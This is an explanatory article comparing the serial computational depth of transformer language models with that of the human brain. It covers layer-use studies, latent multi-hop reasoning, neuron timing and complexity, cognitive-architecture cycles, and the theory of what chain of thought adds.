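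By Redwood's measure, no open model that uses chain of thought has a depth of more than 17,000. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3, have unusually high depth for their number of layers. Redwood blames its own definition of depth for DeepSeek's result. Each of the model's 61 layers twice runs a 100-step normalization procedure, which adds up to 12,200 steps, but each run handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters. Leaving these procedures out shortens the longest path by only 25%, presumably because other long chains of steps run in parallel with them. The definition is less clearly at fault for Kimi-K3, whose extra depth comes from a form of attention that performs a substantial part of the model's computation.

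The depths of closed models are secret, but Redwood would be surprised if any were more than twice as deep as the deepest open ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Among open models, depth tends to grow with roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token, so a model that uses 16 times as many is only about twice as deep.

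### How many layers build on one another

A model may not use all of its depth. If a layer doesn't use what the previous layer added, the two could have run in parallel, so together they contribute only one useful serial step.

Csordás and colleagues looked for such layers in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly using ten grade-school maths problems. They ran each problem with and without one layer and measured how much the contributions of the later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the stack changed them much more than skipping one in the second half. Yet the second-half layers mattered just as much for predicting the next token. The researchers also tried skipping a layer only while the model processed the earlier tokens. Skipping a second-half layer this way barely affected later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. They concluded that the second-half layers mostly refine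 the probabilities of the next token, largely independently of one another.

If models reasoned step by step through their layers, harder problems should use more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with competition maths problems of increasing difficulty and with questions that chain together more and more facts. For each, they averaged the positions of the layers, weighting each layer by its influence on later ones. The average did not rise with difficulty. They also compared two Qwen models, with 28 and 48 layers. A layer's state in the deeper model was easiest to predict from the layer at the same relative depth in the shallower one, so the extra layers seem to divide similar work into smaller steps.

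Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to measure how many layers are useful in the Qwen2.5 models. One measure finds where layers switch from mostly erasing information to mostly strengthening what is already there. In a 64-layer model working on grade-school maths, this was layer 46, or 73% of the way up. Another finds where the model's five most likely next tokens begin to overlap with its final five. For the same model and task, this was layer 59, or 94% of the way up.

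With one exception, the first measure put the switch between 56% and 75% of the way up, whatever the size of the model or the difficulty of the task. Extra training in long chains of thought didn't noticeably move it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures are unstable. In a small model, one of these put the switch at layer 20 for completing everyday descriptions and at layer 1 for maths. It would be risky to estimate a model's true depth by multiplying its number of layers by any of these percentages.

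Changing the order of the layers is a more direct test. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 2 7B, an older model with 32 layers. They ran layers 4 to 29 in pairs, giving both layers in a pair the same input, which cut the depth to 19 layers. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, rose from 6.2 to 9.1. Putting layers 15 to 25 in random order had about the same effect.

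Calvo González and colleagues describe the loss from pairing as minor. It's small for a model that lost 13 of its 32 serial steps without retraining, but perplexity rose by almost half, so the order of those layers mattered somewhat.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, found signs that some models use more layers for harder problems. They tested models on short family stories, each containing a chain of 2 to 10 relationships. For example, if John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, the model has to work out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The answer is always a single token, so all the reasoning has to happen in one pass. At each layer, the researchers worked out what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers began to appear several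 layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most of the smaller models showed little difference. Some models used their depth more adaptively after extra training on the stories.

The earlier studies averaged their results over all the tokens in an answer, which could have hidden an effect like this. Csordás and colleagues also found that small models they trained from scratch on maths did use more layers for later steps, an exception to their own result. The transformer design evidently allows a model to use its depth this way, even if the usual training of large models doesn't encourage it much.

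### Recall and planning in a single pass

Another approach is to give a model a question that takes several dependent steps and have it answer without writing out any reasoning. One such question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model has to recall that the atomic number is 37 before it can recall who won in 1937. Researchers call each step a hop.

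Shortcuts can make such tests unreliable. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" just because her name and the country often appear together in its training data. The researchers therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training data.

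*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided the problem by teaching models invented facts. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one was real. Each model had the same number of layers in both cases, so layer count can't explain the difference. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that models often find the intermediate fact but fail to use it in higher layers. Each layer runs only once per pass, so a fact that emerges late can't reach a lower layer that might have been able to use it.

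Newer models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested several on facts they already knew and chose questions that were hard to answer by guessing or shortcuts. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. For example, Gemini correctly named the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union matches Alexander Pushkin's age at death. The three steps are that Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state to join, and its state flower is goldenrod. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

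Google does not let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and marked any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. He sees a small chance that some hidden reasoning got through, which would make the scores too high, but the unusual set-up may also have lowered them.

Greenblatt's other results suggest that the number of layers is not the main obstacle. When he put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Its layers were therefore enough for four dependent lookups when it didn't have to recall the facts from training. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 89% of questions that asked for the sum of two facts, which it could recall in parallel, but only 60% of questions where it needed the first fact to find the second.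 The two sets of questions differed in other ways, so this comparison is rough.

Adding meaningless text after the question, in this case a count from 1 to 300, also raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score from 46% to 60%. The extra tokens go through the layers in parallel and add almost nothing to the serial depth, so the improvement must come mainly from the added capacity for parallel computation.

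In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested planning instead of recall. They gave models a map with several equally long branches running out from a centre, named the end point of one branch, and asked for the first stop on the way there. Nothing near the centre shows which branch is right, so the model has to trace the route internally. In training, the models learned only from whether the final answer was right.

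A small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch managed three steps but failed at four, and adding layers did not help. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after extra training. GPT-5.4 reached seven, with its reasoning turned off and a few worked examples in the prompt. These results use a lenient standard, counting a model as reaching a given number of steps if it did detectably better than chance.

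The layers could still do more than this. Some models trained on five-step routes could solve eight-step ones, although no model trained directly on routes of six to eight steps did better than random guessing. Xu and colleagues also point to earlier work in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long routes handled at least 15 steps almost perfectly in a single pass. The difficulty seems to be discovering a method when only the final answer gives any feedback.

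For a comparison with the brain, circuit depth is therefore an upper limit on the serial work in a pass, while the number of hops or planning steps shows how much of that work a model uses for reasoning. That number is small for the models tested so far, but it is much easier to raise if a model can write out intermediate steps. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out each step of the route, the models solved 20-step routes, the longest in the study, after 20 training updates.

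## Counting the serial steps in the brain

Researchers estimate the brain's serial depth from timing because nobody has a full design for the brain, as Google has for Gemma 3 27B. They measure how long a person takes to perform a simple mental act and divide by the duration of one neuron stage. The result is the largest number of stages that could have happened one after another. If an act takes 500 milliseconds and each stage takes 5 milliseconds, that number is 100.

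### The hundred-step rule

Writers usually trace this argument to a 1982 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, call it the hundred-step rule. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds for each basic computing step. The brain therefore solves difficult problems of vision and language in about a hundred steps, while the best AI programs of the 1980s needed millions and were far less general.

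The figure of a hundred steps is approximate. If each neuron stage takes 5 to 10 milliseconds, 50 to 100 stages fit in half a second, and if each takes 3 milliseconds, about 170 fit. Not all of the half-second is available for thinking, because the light-sensitive cells of the eye take tens of milliseconds to respond and the muscles of the mouth or hand take time to move.

Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, used the rule to argue that the brain must store its knowledge in the connections between neurons, where much of it can act at the same time. Many cognitive scientists thought of the brain as something like an ordinary computer, in which a central processor fetches facts from a passive memory and works through them in order. Feldman argued that such a system built from neurons would be too slow by many orders of magnitude.

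The rule limits only the number of dependent stages, not the total work, because a stage can involve one neuron or billions. If every neuron has 10,000 inputs, a neuron can combine 10,000 signals in one stage, 100 million in two, and a trillion in three, provided the connections don't overlap. A trillion is more than ten times the number of neurons in the brain. A short chain can therefore involve an enormous amount of parallel work, so the rule can't be used to estimate the brain's arithmetic per second.

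The number of neurons also limits how far the brain can reduce its serial steps by doing more work in parallel. Each eye sends the brain about a million fibres, and Feldman considered a brain with a separate neuron for every pair of them, to check for a line between the two points. This method would take very few serial steps, but it would need about a trillion neurons, and he estimated that the brain has a hundred billion.

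Each stage also involves more than a single addition. In the units that Brown-Cohen and colleagues used for Gemma, even the simplest model of a neuron with 10,000 inputs takes 15 steps, so a hundred stages would take about 1,500 steps. In a related comparison of hardware, Feldman and colleagues accepted that electronic parts switch a million times faster than neurons, but noted that an element on a conventional chip rarely fed even six others, while a neuron can feed thousands.

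### Ten stages in a glance

Anatomy provides a separate count of the steps in vision. Signals leave the retina at the back of the eye, pass through a relay deep in the brain, and reach a part of the cortex called V1. From there they go through a series of areas to the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, where some neurons respond only to complex things such as faces.

In 1989, Simon Thorpe and Michel Imbert used the visual system to make a tighter version of the timing argument, which Thorpe, Delorme and VanRullen restate in *Spike-based strategies for rapid processing* (2001). Some neurons in the primate brain respond selectively to faces, food or familiar objects only 100 to 150 milliseconds after the object appears. Information from the light-sensitive cells has to cross about ten layers of neurons to reach them, so each layer can take little more than 10 milliseconds.

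Feldman assumed the duration of a stage and calculated the number of stages, while Thorpe and Imbert took the number from anatomy and calculated the duration. Their estimated duration is close to the 5 to 10 milliseconds estimated from studies of single neurons, which makes both arguments more believable.

Thorpe and Gautrais, in *Rapid Visual Processing using Spike Asynchrony*, report that neurons in the relay typically respond 30 to 50 milliseconds after an image appears, and those at the end of the route, in the front of the temporal lobe, after 80 to 100. Each area in between adds about 10 milliseconds. Signals travel along fibres within the cortex at less than a metre per second, so Thorpe and Gautrais estimated that only 5 to 10 milliseconds remain for computing at each cortical stage. A signal probably crosses at least two synapses in each area, so a single neuron stage would take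 closer to 5 milliseconds than 10.

These times are for the earliest responses. Each area starts responding before the previous one has finished, and in a simulation by Thorpe and Gautrais, the three layers of simulated neurons were active at largely the same times. The 10 milliseconds between areas is therefore the delay for the fastest signals, and each area keeps processing for much longer than that.

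People are about as fast as the monkeys in these experiments. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked people to decide whether each one contained an animal. They recorded electrical activity in the brain because reaction times would have included the time to move a hand. About 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, a signal developed that was specific to the trials on which people had to hold back their response. By then the brain must have distinguished photographs with animals from those without.

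Practice did not shorten this time. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks. Afterwards, the participants categorized new scenes as quickly as the familiar ones. The researchers concluded that the number of stages cannot be reduced. This result would be expected if the number of stages depends on anatomy, but also if each stage takes a minimum time.

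Other routes are faster. Thorpe and colleagues mention neurons in the auditory cortex of bats that respond only 8 milliseconds after a sound begins. The signal passes through several stages before it reaches the cortex, so each can take only a couple of milliseconds. *Spiking Neurons have more Computational Power than Sigmoidal Neurons* cites a blowfly that adjusts its flight within 30 milliseconds of seeing something, also through several synapses. So 5 to 10 milliseconds is a reasonable figure for the cortex, but not a limit on neurons in general.

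If each stage takes 10 milliseconds, a neuron that fires fewer than 100 times a second can send at most one spike before the next stage has to respond. One spike from one neuron carries little information, but a group of neurons can carry much more. Thorpe and colleagues compared several codes for a group of ten neurons. If the next stage registers only how many of them fired, there are 11 possible messages. If it also registers the order in which all ten fired, there are 3,628,800. In Thorpe and Gautrais's simulation, each cell in the model retina could fire only once per image. The simulated network, which had about 700,000 neurons and 35 million connections, could still pick out edges by their orientation.

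### Steps inside a neuron

Counting a neuron stage as one step ignores what happens inside the neuron, much as counting a transformer layer as one step ignores its six matrix multiplications. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure this complexity by finding how large an artificial network must be to imitate a single neuron.

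The researchers used a detailed computer simulation of a rat pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron. They sent random patterns of spikes to synapses all over its dendrites. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict, from the same input, the voltage in the cell body and the timing of each spike the cell fired, to the millisecond.

The researchers first tested the method on a much simpler model neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires when it reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit, given the previous 80 milliseconds of input, imitated it very well. Ordinary networks, even deep and wide ones, failed to imitate the realistic cell, but a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights at each successive moment, succeeded. It had seven layers of 128 units each, and its predictions accounted for 94.6% of the variation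 in voltage. It scored 0.991 on a standard measure of spike prediction, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers.

Most of that depth came from one kind of molecule, the NMDA receptor, which sits at many synapses. How much current it lets through depends on the voltage around it, so the effect of one input depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses. The current is also slow, taking about 2 milliseconds to build up and about 70 to fade in the simulation, so inputs tens of milliseconds apart could still affect each other. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer imitated it as well as the seven-layer network had imitated the full cell.

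They also simulated a single branch of a dendrite with nine synapses, this time with the receptors in place. One hidden layer of four units was enough to model it. One of those units responded most strongly when the synapses became active in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. A dendrite can therefore respond to the sequence of its inputs before the cell sends a spike.

The seven layers measure how hard it is for one type of network to imitate a neuron, and another type gives a different number. Beniaguev and colleagues call their result an upper bound and say that a wider search would probably find something simpler. The result therefore doesn't show that a hundred neuron stages are worth 700 layers, which would be about eleven times as many as Gemma has.

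*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that keeps a small set of memory values, which fade at different rates. At every time step, the network updates these values from the new input and the old values. It reached the same standard with about 53,000 parameters instead of roughly 10 million, and a version that first grouped neighbouring synapses into branches needed only about 8,000.

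This network has one hidden layer, but it runs once for every millisecond of input, and each run depends on the one before. The most useful memory values took about 25 milliseconds to fade, and the network makes 25 updates in a row over that time. So the same simulated cell corresponds to seven layers in one imitation and 25 sequential updates in the other, and neither number is a count of events in the cell.

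The seven layers also differ from a neuron in their timing. A computer runs them one after another, starting when it has the whole window of past input. In a neuron, currents flow and voltages spread along all the branches continuously, and the cell is already responding to early inputs when later ones arrive, so there is no point where one "layer" ends and the next begins. If seven layers did run in sequence within a stage of 5 to 10 milliseconds, each would last about a millisecond, far less than the NMDA currents that make the extra layers necessary.

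Networks have needed fewer layers in studies that required a less exact imitation of the neuron. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that a two-layer network could predict the output of a pyramidal cell, with the dendrites as the hidden layer and the cell body as the output. Early work of this kind tried to reproduce the average firing rate, not the time of each spike. *Challenging the point neuron dogma* extends the two-layer description to fast-spiking basket cells.

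The rat's cell may also be simpler than a human one. Another review, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, describes a comparison in which networks of the same width and depth imitated human neurons less accurately than rat neurons. Human pyramidal cells have larger and more complex dendrites, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage.

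One advantage of the two-layer description over the deeper networks for counting serial steps is that its layers correspond to parts of the cell. A branch has to combine its inputs before the cell body can use the result, so the second operation depends on the first. If each operation takes half of a neuron stage, which is only a guess, then each lasts 2.5 to 5 milliseconds and the brain completes 200 to 400 such steps a second. The step inside the dendrite can be a substantial computation. *Dendrites and Efficiency* cites experiments in which certain calcium channels allow dendrites to solve the "exclusive or" problem, responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. Researchers had thought that this required a network with more than one layer.

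Neurons don't always need spikes to signal each other. In the retina, the light-sensitive cells and the cells they feed mostly use smoothly varying voltages, known as graded signals, and spikes normally begin with the next cells in the chain. Counting only spikes would therefore miss the beginning of Thorpe and Imbert's route, which a count of neuron stages includes.

### Loops and longer thoughts

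A glance takes ten serial stages, but the brain has no fixed number of layers. Neurons in the cortex send signals back to earlier areas and to their neighbours as well as forwards, so a signal can return to neurons that have already handled it. Each trip around the loop adds serial steps without adding neurons, so the chain can grow longer the longer a person thinks. At 5 to 10 milliseconds per stage, 100 to 200 stages fit in a second, and 360,000 to 720,000 fit in an hour.

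Loops may matter even in quick perception. Feldman and colleagues illustrated this with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that people can see in either of two orientations. When the perceived orientation flips, the apparent position of every corner changes too, all in less than half a second. Their model has 26 units and 138 links. Units that fit the same orientation excite one another, while rival units suppress one another, so each unit keeps adjusting to the rest until the network settles on one complete interpretation. This process hardly resembles a single sweep from input to output, and its serial depth is the number of rounds the network needs to settle.

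Loops also make it hard to say what in the brain corresponds to a layer of a neural network. Researchers often match one layer to one cortical area. *The neuroscience of transformers* instead proposes that a layer corresponds to a module made of several of the cortex's thin sheets of cells and the loops between them. If so, a signal could go around a loop several times within one layer, and a count of the areas between the eye and the temporal lobe would not include those repeated passes.

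The number of stages that fit into a period of time is only an upper limit on the number of serial steps. Activity can circulate in a loop just to keep a telephone number in mind, without working out anything new. Someone who stares at a wall for an hour has not completed 360,000 steps of reasoning, even if that many stages fit into the hour. Counting a transformer's layers has the same problem, because many of the later layers make little use of one another's results. For the brain, one way to address this is to look for a larger step that a person's thinking visibly depends on.

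### The pace of deliberate thought

Cognitive architectures are computer models of how the human mind works in general. Several of the best known, including ACT-R, Soar and EPIC, represent skills as rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that". On each cycle, the model compares its rules with the contents of working memory, the small store of information a person is using at the moment. It then carries out a rule that fits (or several at once, in EPIC), which changes the situation for the next cycle. The model compares the rules in parallel, but each cycle has to wait for the one before, so a cycle is a serial step.

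The designers of these models usually set the cycle at about 50 milliseconds, or 20 cycles a second. John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom adopted this figure in 2017 in *A Standard Model of the Mind*, an attempt to describe what the main architectures have in common. The figure comes mostly from fitting models to how long people take to do tasks, and nobody has found a clock in the brain that runs at this rate. In 1983, Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell estimated the cycle at 70 milliseconds, with a plausible range of 25 to 170, so the usual value could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

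Experiments on memory give a similar pace. In 1966, the psychologist Saul Sternberg asked people to memorize between one and six digits, then showed them a test digit and asked whether it was in the set. Each extra digit in the set added about 38 milliseconds to the response time. Because Sternberg measured the increase per digit, this figure excludes the time needed to see the test digit and press a lever. He concluded that people compare the test digit with each remembered digit in turn, at about 26 comparisons a second.

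Each extra digit in the set added the same amount of time whether or not the set contained the digit people were looking for. If people stopped as soon as they found a match, each extra digit should have added less time when the match was there, because they would check only about half the set on average. Sternberg inferred that people go through the whole set every time. Critics proposed instead that the brain makes all the comparisons in parallel, but that each one runs more slowly when there are more of them.

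Sternberg's comparisons are also serial in a weaker sense than the layers of a transformer. Checking whether the test digit is a 7 does not require knowing whether it is a 3, so a brain with enough spare capacity could do both checks at once. If people do check the digits in turn, it is because they lack the capacity to check them together, as when a single adder has to do every addition.

Two operations are strictly dependent when the second needs the result of the first. Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene tested such a pair in 2009, in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*. People saw a digit, added or subtracted two, and decided whether the result was larger or smaller than five. If the digit was 4 and the instruction was to add, the right answer was "larger", since 4 + 2 = 6. But 4 is smaller than 5, so someone who started the comparison before finishing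 the addition would at first lean towards the wrong answer.

Sackur and Dehaene found that people did the addition and the comparison roughly in order, but the comparison seemed to begin before the addition had finished, using the digit on the screen rather than the sum. Deliberate steps can thus overlap a little, and part of the overlapping work is wasted. Dividing a thought's total time by the time for one step is therefore a risky way to count its steps.

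The experiment also suggests that chaining operations is slower than doing each one alone. When the digit appeared too briefly for people to see it consciously, they could still do each operation by itself but could not chain the two. Farisco and colleagues give a figure of about 300 milliseconds for a signal to reach consciousness. If every link in a chain of reasoning had to wait that long, a person could complete only about three links a second. Nobody has shown that every link must wait that long, and an intermediate result already in the brain may become conscious sooner than a new image.

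These larger steps contain many smaller ones. A 50-millisecond cycle has room for 5 to 10 neuron stages, and a 300-millisecond link has room for 30 to 60. The often-quoted estimate that people think at about 10 bits a second can't be compared with these counts, because it measures information rather than steps.

The brain's serial rate therefore ranges from about 3 to about 500 steps a second, depending on what counts as a step. The table below gives the rate for recognizing pictures as if each recognition had to finish before the next began, but in practice they can overlap.

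| Candidate step | Duration | Steps per second | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage of a bat's hearing | about 2 ms | about 500 | Unusually fast route |
| Work of a dendrite or a cell body | 2.5–5 ms | 200–400 | Assumes an equal split of the neuron stage |
| Neuron stage in the cortex | 5–10 ms | 100–200 | Some stages may add nothing new |
| Comparison with one remembered digit | about 38 ms | about 26 | Comparisons may run in parallel |
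| Cycle of a cognitive architecture | 50–70 ms | 14–20 | Comes from fitting models to task times |
| Recognition of an animal in a picture | about 150 ms | about 7 | Includes delays in the eye |
| Conscious link in a chain of reasoning | about 300 ms | about 3 | Links may not all take this long |

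## How generating tokens adds serial steps

Loops in the brain let a chain of neuron stages grow for as long as a person keeps thinking. A standard transformer has no loops inside a forward pass, so one pass can't go deeper than its stack of layers. Generating tokens lets the chain continue across passes, because each new token becomes input to the next pass.

### The way back to the first layer

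Within a pass, information moves up through the layers and forward from earlier tokens to later ones, but never down. Layer 41 can use what layer 40 computed for an earlier token, but layer 5 can't. A chain of dependent steps within a pass can therefore include each layer only once, however long the text is.

A generated token gets around this. The model chooses the token from the output of its last layer, and the token enters the first layer at the start of the next pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an ordinary transformer has no other way to pass information from later layers to earlier ones. If the model has *L* layers and writes *N* tokens, the longest possible chain runs through the whole stack once per token, for a total of

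*N* × *L*

layer steps. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so an answer of 1,000 tokens allows a chain of up to 62,000 layers, or 373,000 matrix multiplications.

Each generated token feeds very little information back into the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a test model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so one token conveys at most log<sub>2</sub> 151,936, or about 17 bits. The same model has 28 layers and uses 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. If each number takes 16 bits, that is 32,768 bits per layer and more than 900,000 bits in all, over 50,000 times as much as the token conveys.

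The model doesn't have to start again from those 17 bits. In the standard method of generating text, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) describe it in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, each step can also attend to the hidden states of all earlier tokens, which are the lists of numbers that the layers produced for them. But later passes can use a result only in layers above the one where it first appeared. If it first appeared in layer 50 of Gemma 3 27B, they can use it from layer 51, which leaves 12 layers to work on it. If the model outputs the result as a token, all 62 layers can work on it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the result to zero.

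### What one pass can compute

Theorists study what a transformer with the best possible parameters could compute as its input gets longer and its number of layers stays fixed. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews the results. If the number of bits of numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length, as is commonly assumed, one forward pass can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. These are the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in that length. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or "majority", which is on when more than half of its inputs are on.

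Except for NOT gates, these gates can take any number of inputs, while the count for Gemma used two-input gates. So attending to a longer text adds no depth in this theory, although it added a few steps in the Gemma count.

TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can multiply two long numbers and add up a long list of them. If the precision stays fixed as the input grows, the class shrinks to AC<sup>0</sup>, which has no majority gates. AC<sup>0</sup> circuits can't tell whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

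Most theorists believe, but nobody has proved, that TC<sup>0</sup> leaves out many problems that ordinary computers solve easily, such as determining whether a route connects two points in a network. When Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026, it was still unknown whether TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most results about what a single pass cannot do therefore depend on unproven assumptions.

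### What a chain of thought adds

The benefit of a chain of thought depends on how its length grows with the length of the question, *n*. A chain of only about log *n* tokens doesn't let the model solve any problem outside TC<sup>0</sup>, because a wide circuit could try every possible chain in parallel, check which one the model would have written, and use the answer that goes with it. If every token is either 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens, and *n* possible chains of log<sub>2</sub> *n* tokens. Trying more chains makes the circuit bigger but not noticeably deeper.

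Longer chains let transformers solve more problems. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of tokens grows in proportion to *n*, transformers can handle every regular language. These are the problems that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve by reading the input once, such as keeping track of a few moving objects. If the number of tokens can grow as any polynomial in *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The constructions use slightly unusual transformers, for example with modified normalization. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes would probably be impractical.

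In a related result, Li, Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute any circuit with *T* gates by generating about *T* tokens, even if every gate depends on the one before. Their transformer imitates the circuit one gate at a time. Attention looks up the values of the gate's two inputs, the feedforward part computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as the next token. The circuit's wiring is built into the model's position information, so the proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them.

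Experiments on four problems tested what small transformers learn in training. One problem was to find the combined effect of a list of rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing among five positions. Models that wrote the combined rearrangement after each step did well. Writing the steps also helped a great deal with evaluating circuits and with repeatedly squaring a number, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. For repeated squaring, one layer was enough when the model wrote the steps. The fourth problem, adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, can be solved in parallel. Shallow models handled inputs of reasonable length without writing steps, although writing them still helped, especially with long inputs.

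A chain of thought also gives a model more to learn from during training, and that alone might explain the improvement. The researchers therefore trained other models to predict the same intermediate results within a single pass, without reading them back. On the three problems that are hard to do in parallel, these models did worse than those that wrote out the steps, and the gap was largest for models with few layers. This is good evidence that the extra serial steps matter, at least for small models on artificial problems.

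### Tracking cups through 64 swaps

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone makes 64 swaps, each between two cups. A person watching follows the ball one swap at a time. Each position depends on the one before, so this method has a serial depth of 64.

The swaps can also be combined before anyone knows where the ball is. If the first swap exchanges places 1 and 2 and the second exchanges places 2 and 3, together they move the cup in place 1 to place 3, the cup in place 2 to place 1, and the cup in place 3 to place 2. With enough helpers, 64 swaps become 32 combined moves in the first round, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. After six rounds, a single rearrangement gives the final place of every cup, and one lookup finds the ball. As with the paired addition, this works because the grouping doesn't matter, but here the helpers have to keep the moves in order. They also do more total work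 than the person watching, who only has to follow one cup.

A transformer can do this within a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 4⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ + 5 layers are enough for an input of length *n*, which is 4 × 6 + 5 = 29 layers for 64 swaps. By the same formula, 80 layers are enough for 2<sup>18</sup> swaps, or more than 260,000. If a 29-layer model instead wrote one token for the ball's position after each of the 64 swaps, it would run 64 × 29 = 1,856 layers in sequence.

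Trained models come close to this theory. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to combine long lists of rearrangements of five objects, and recorded the greatest length at which each was at least 95% accurate. The number of layers needed, *d*, roughly followed

*d* = 4.8 log<sub>2</sub> *n* − 15.8,

or 13 layers for a length of 64. Making the models wider (giving each token a longer list of numbers) was a poor substitute. In six-layer models, doubling the width added only about seven to the length. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need a width of about 26,000 to reach 64, although the widest model in the experiment had a width of 1,024. The deeper models had a width of 512. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites these experiments as a sign that depth may have to grow with the logarithm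 of the length for models to learn some problems of this kind.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined the internals of models trained on similar tasks to find which method they used. A model that followed the moves in order would account for one more move with each layer, while a model that combined them in groups would double the number with each layer. They found the doubling pattern, and no evidence that any model followed the moves one by one. Some models also began by working out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements.

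The obvious method takes 64 steps, but the problem's unavoidable depth is its circuit depth, which is at most six rounds and a lookup. For three cups, a circuit of fixed depth can handle any number of swaps. For five or more, theorists believe the depth must grow with the number of swaps, though logarithmic growth is enough. A 64-line written solution is therefore weak evidence that a problem needed 64 steps.

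### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Some problems seem to have no such shortcut. According to the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, proposed by Liu and colleagues, these include many important problems in machine learning, such as reasoning, decision making and predicting how physical systems change. On this view, progress on these problems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation.

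Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows only as some power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Tracking cups is a parallel problem by this definition, but Li, Liu and colleagues call it inherently serial because they require a parallel problem to be solvable at a fixed depth. The term can therefore describe a problem that takes six rounds or one that takes thousands.

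One of the best examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. To find the state of a cell after a thousand updates, the obvious method is to compute every row in turn. As far as anyone knows, combining updates in pairs doesn't help much, because the effect of many updates has no description as short as that of many swaps of five cups, which always amount to one of just 120 rearrangements. Rule 110 can also imitate any computer, so a fast parallel method for predicting it would give one for every problem in P.

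The case is less certain for ordinary reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that school maths problems resemble circuits, since each result feeds into later ones. They also cite experiments on four maths benchmarks in which long chains of thought beat a majority vote among several shorter attempts using the same total number of tokens. This favours serial work, but voting is a crude use of parallel computation because the separate attempts can't share partial results. They cite another experiment, on controlling a simulated humanoid, in which networks with 8 layers of width 256 did better than networks with 4 layers of width 4,096.

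The hypothesis is also of little use for problems outside P, where the main obstacle is the amount of computation. It concerns how depth grows with the size of a problem, so it can't determine how many serial steps a particular maths question needs, which a comparison with a brain would require.

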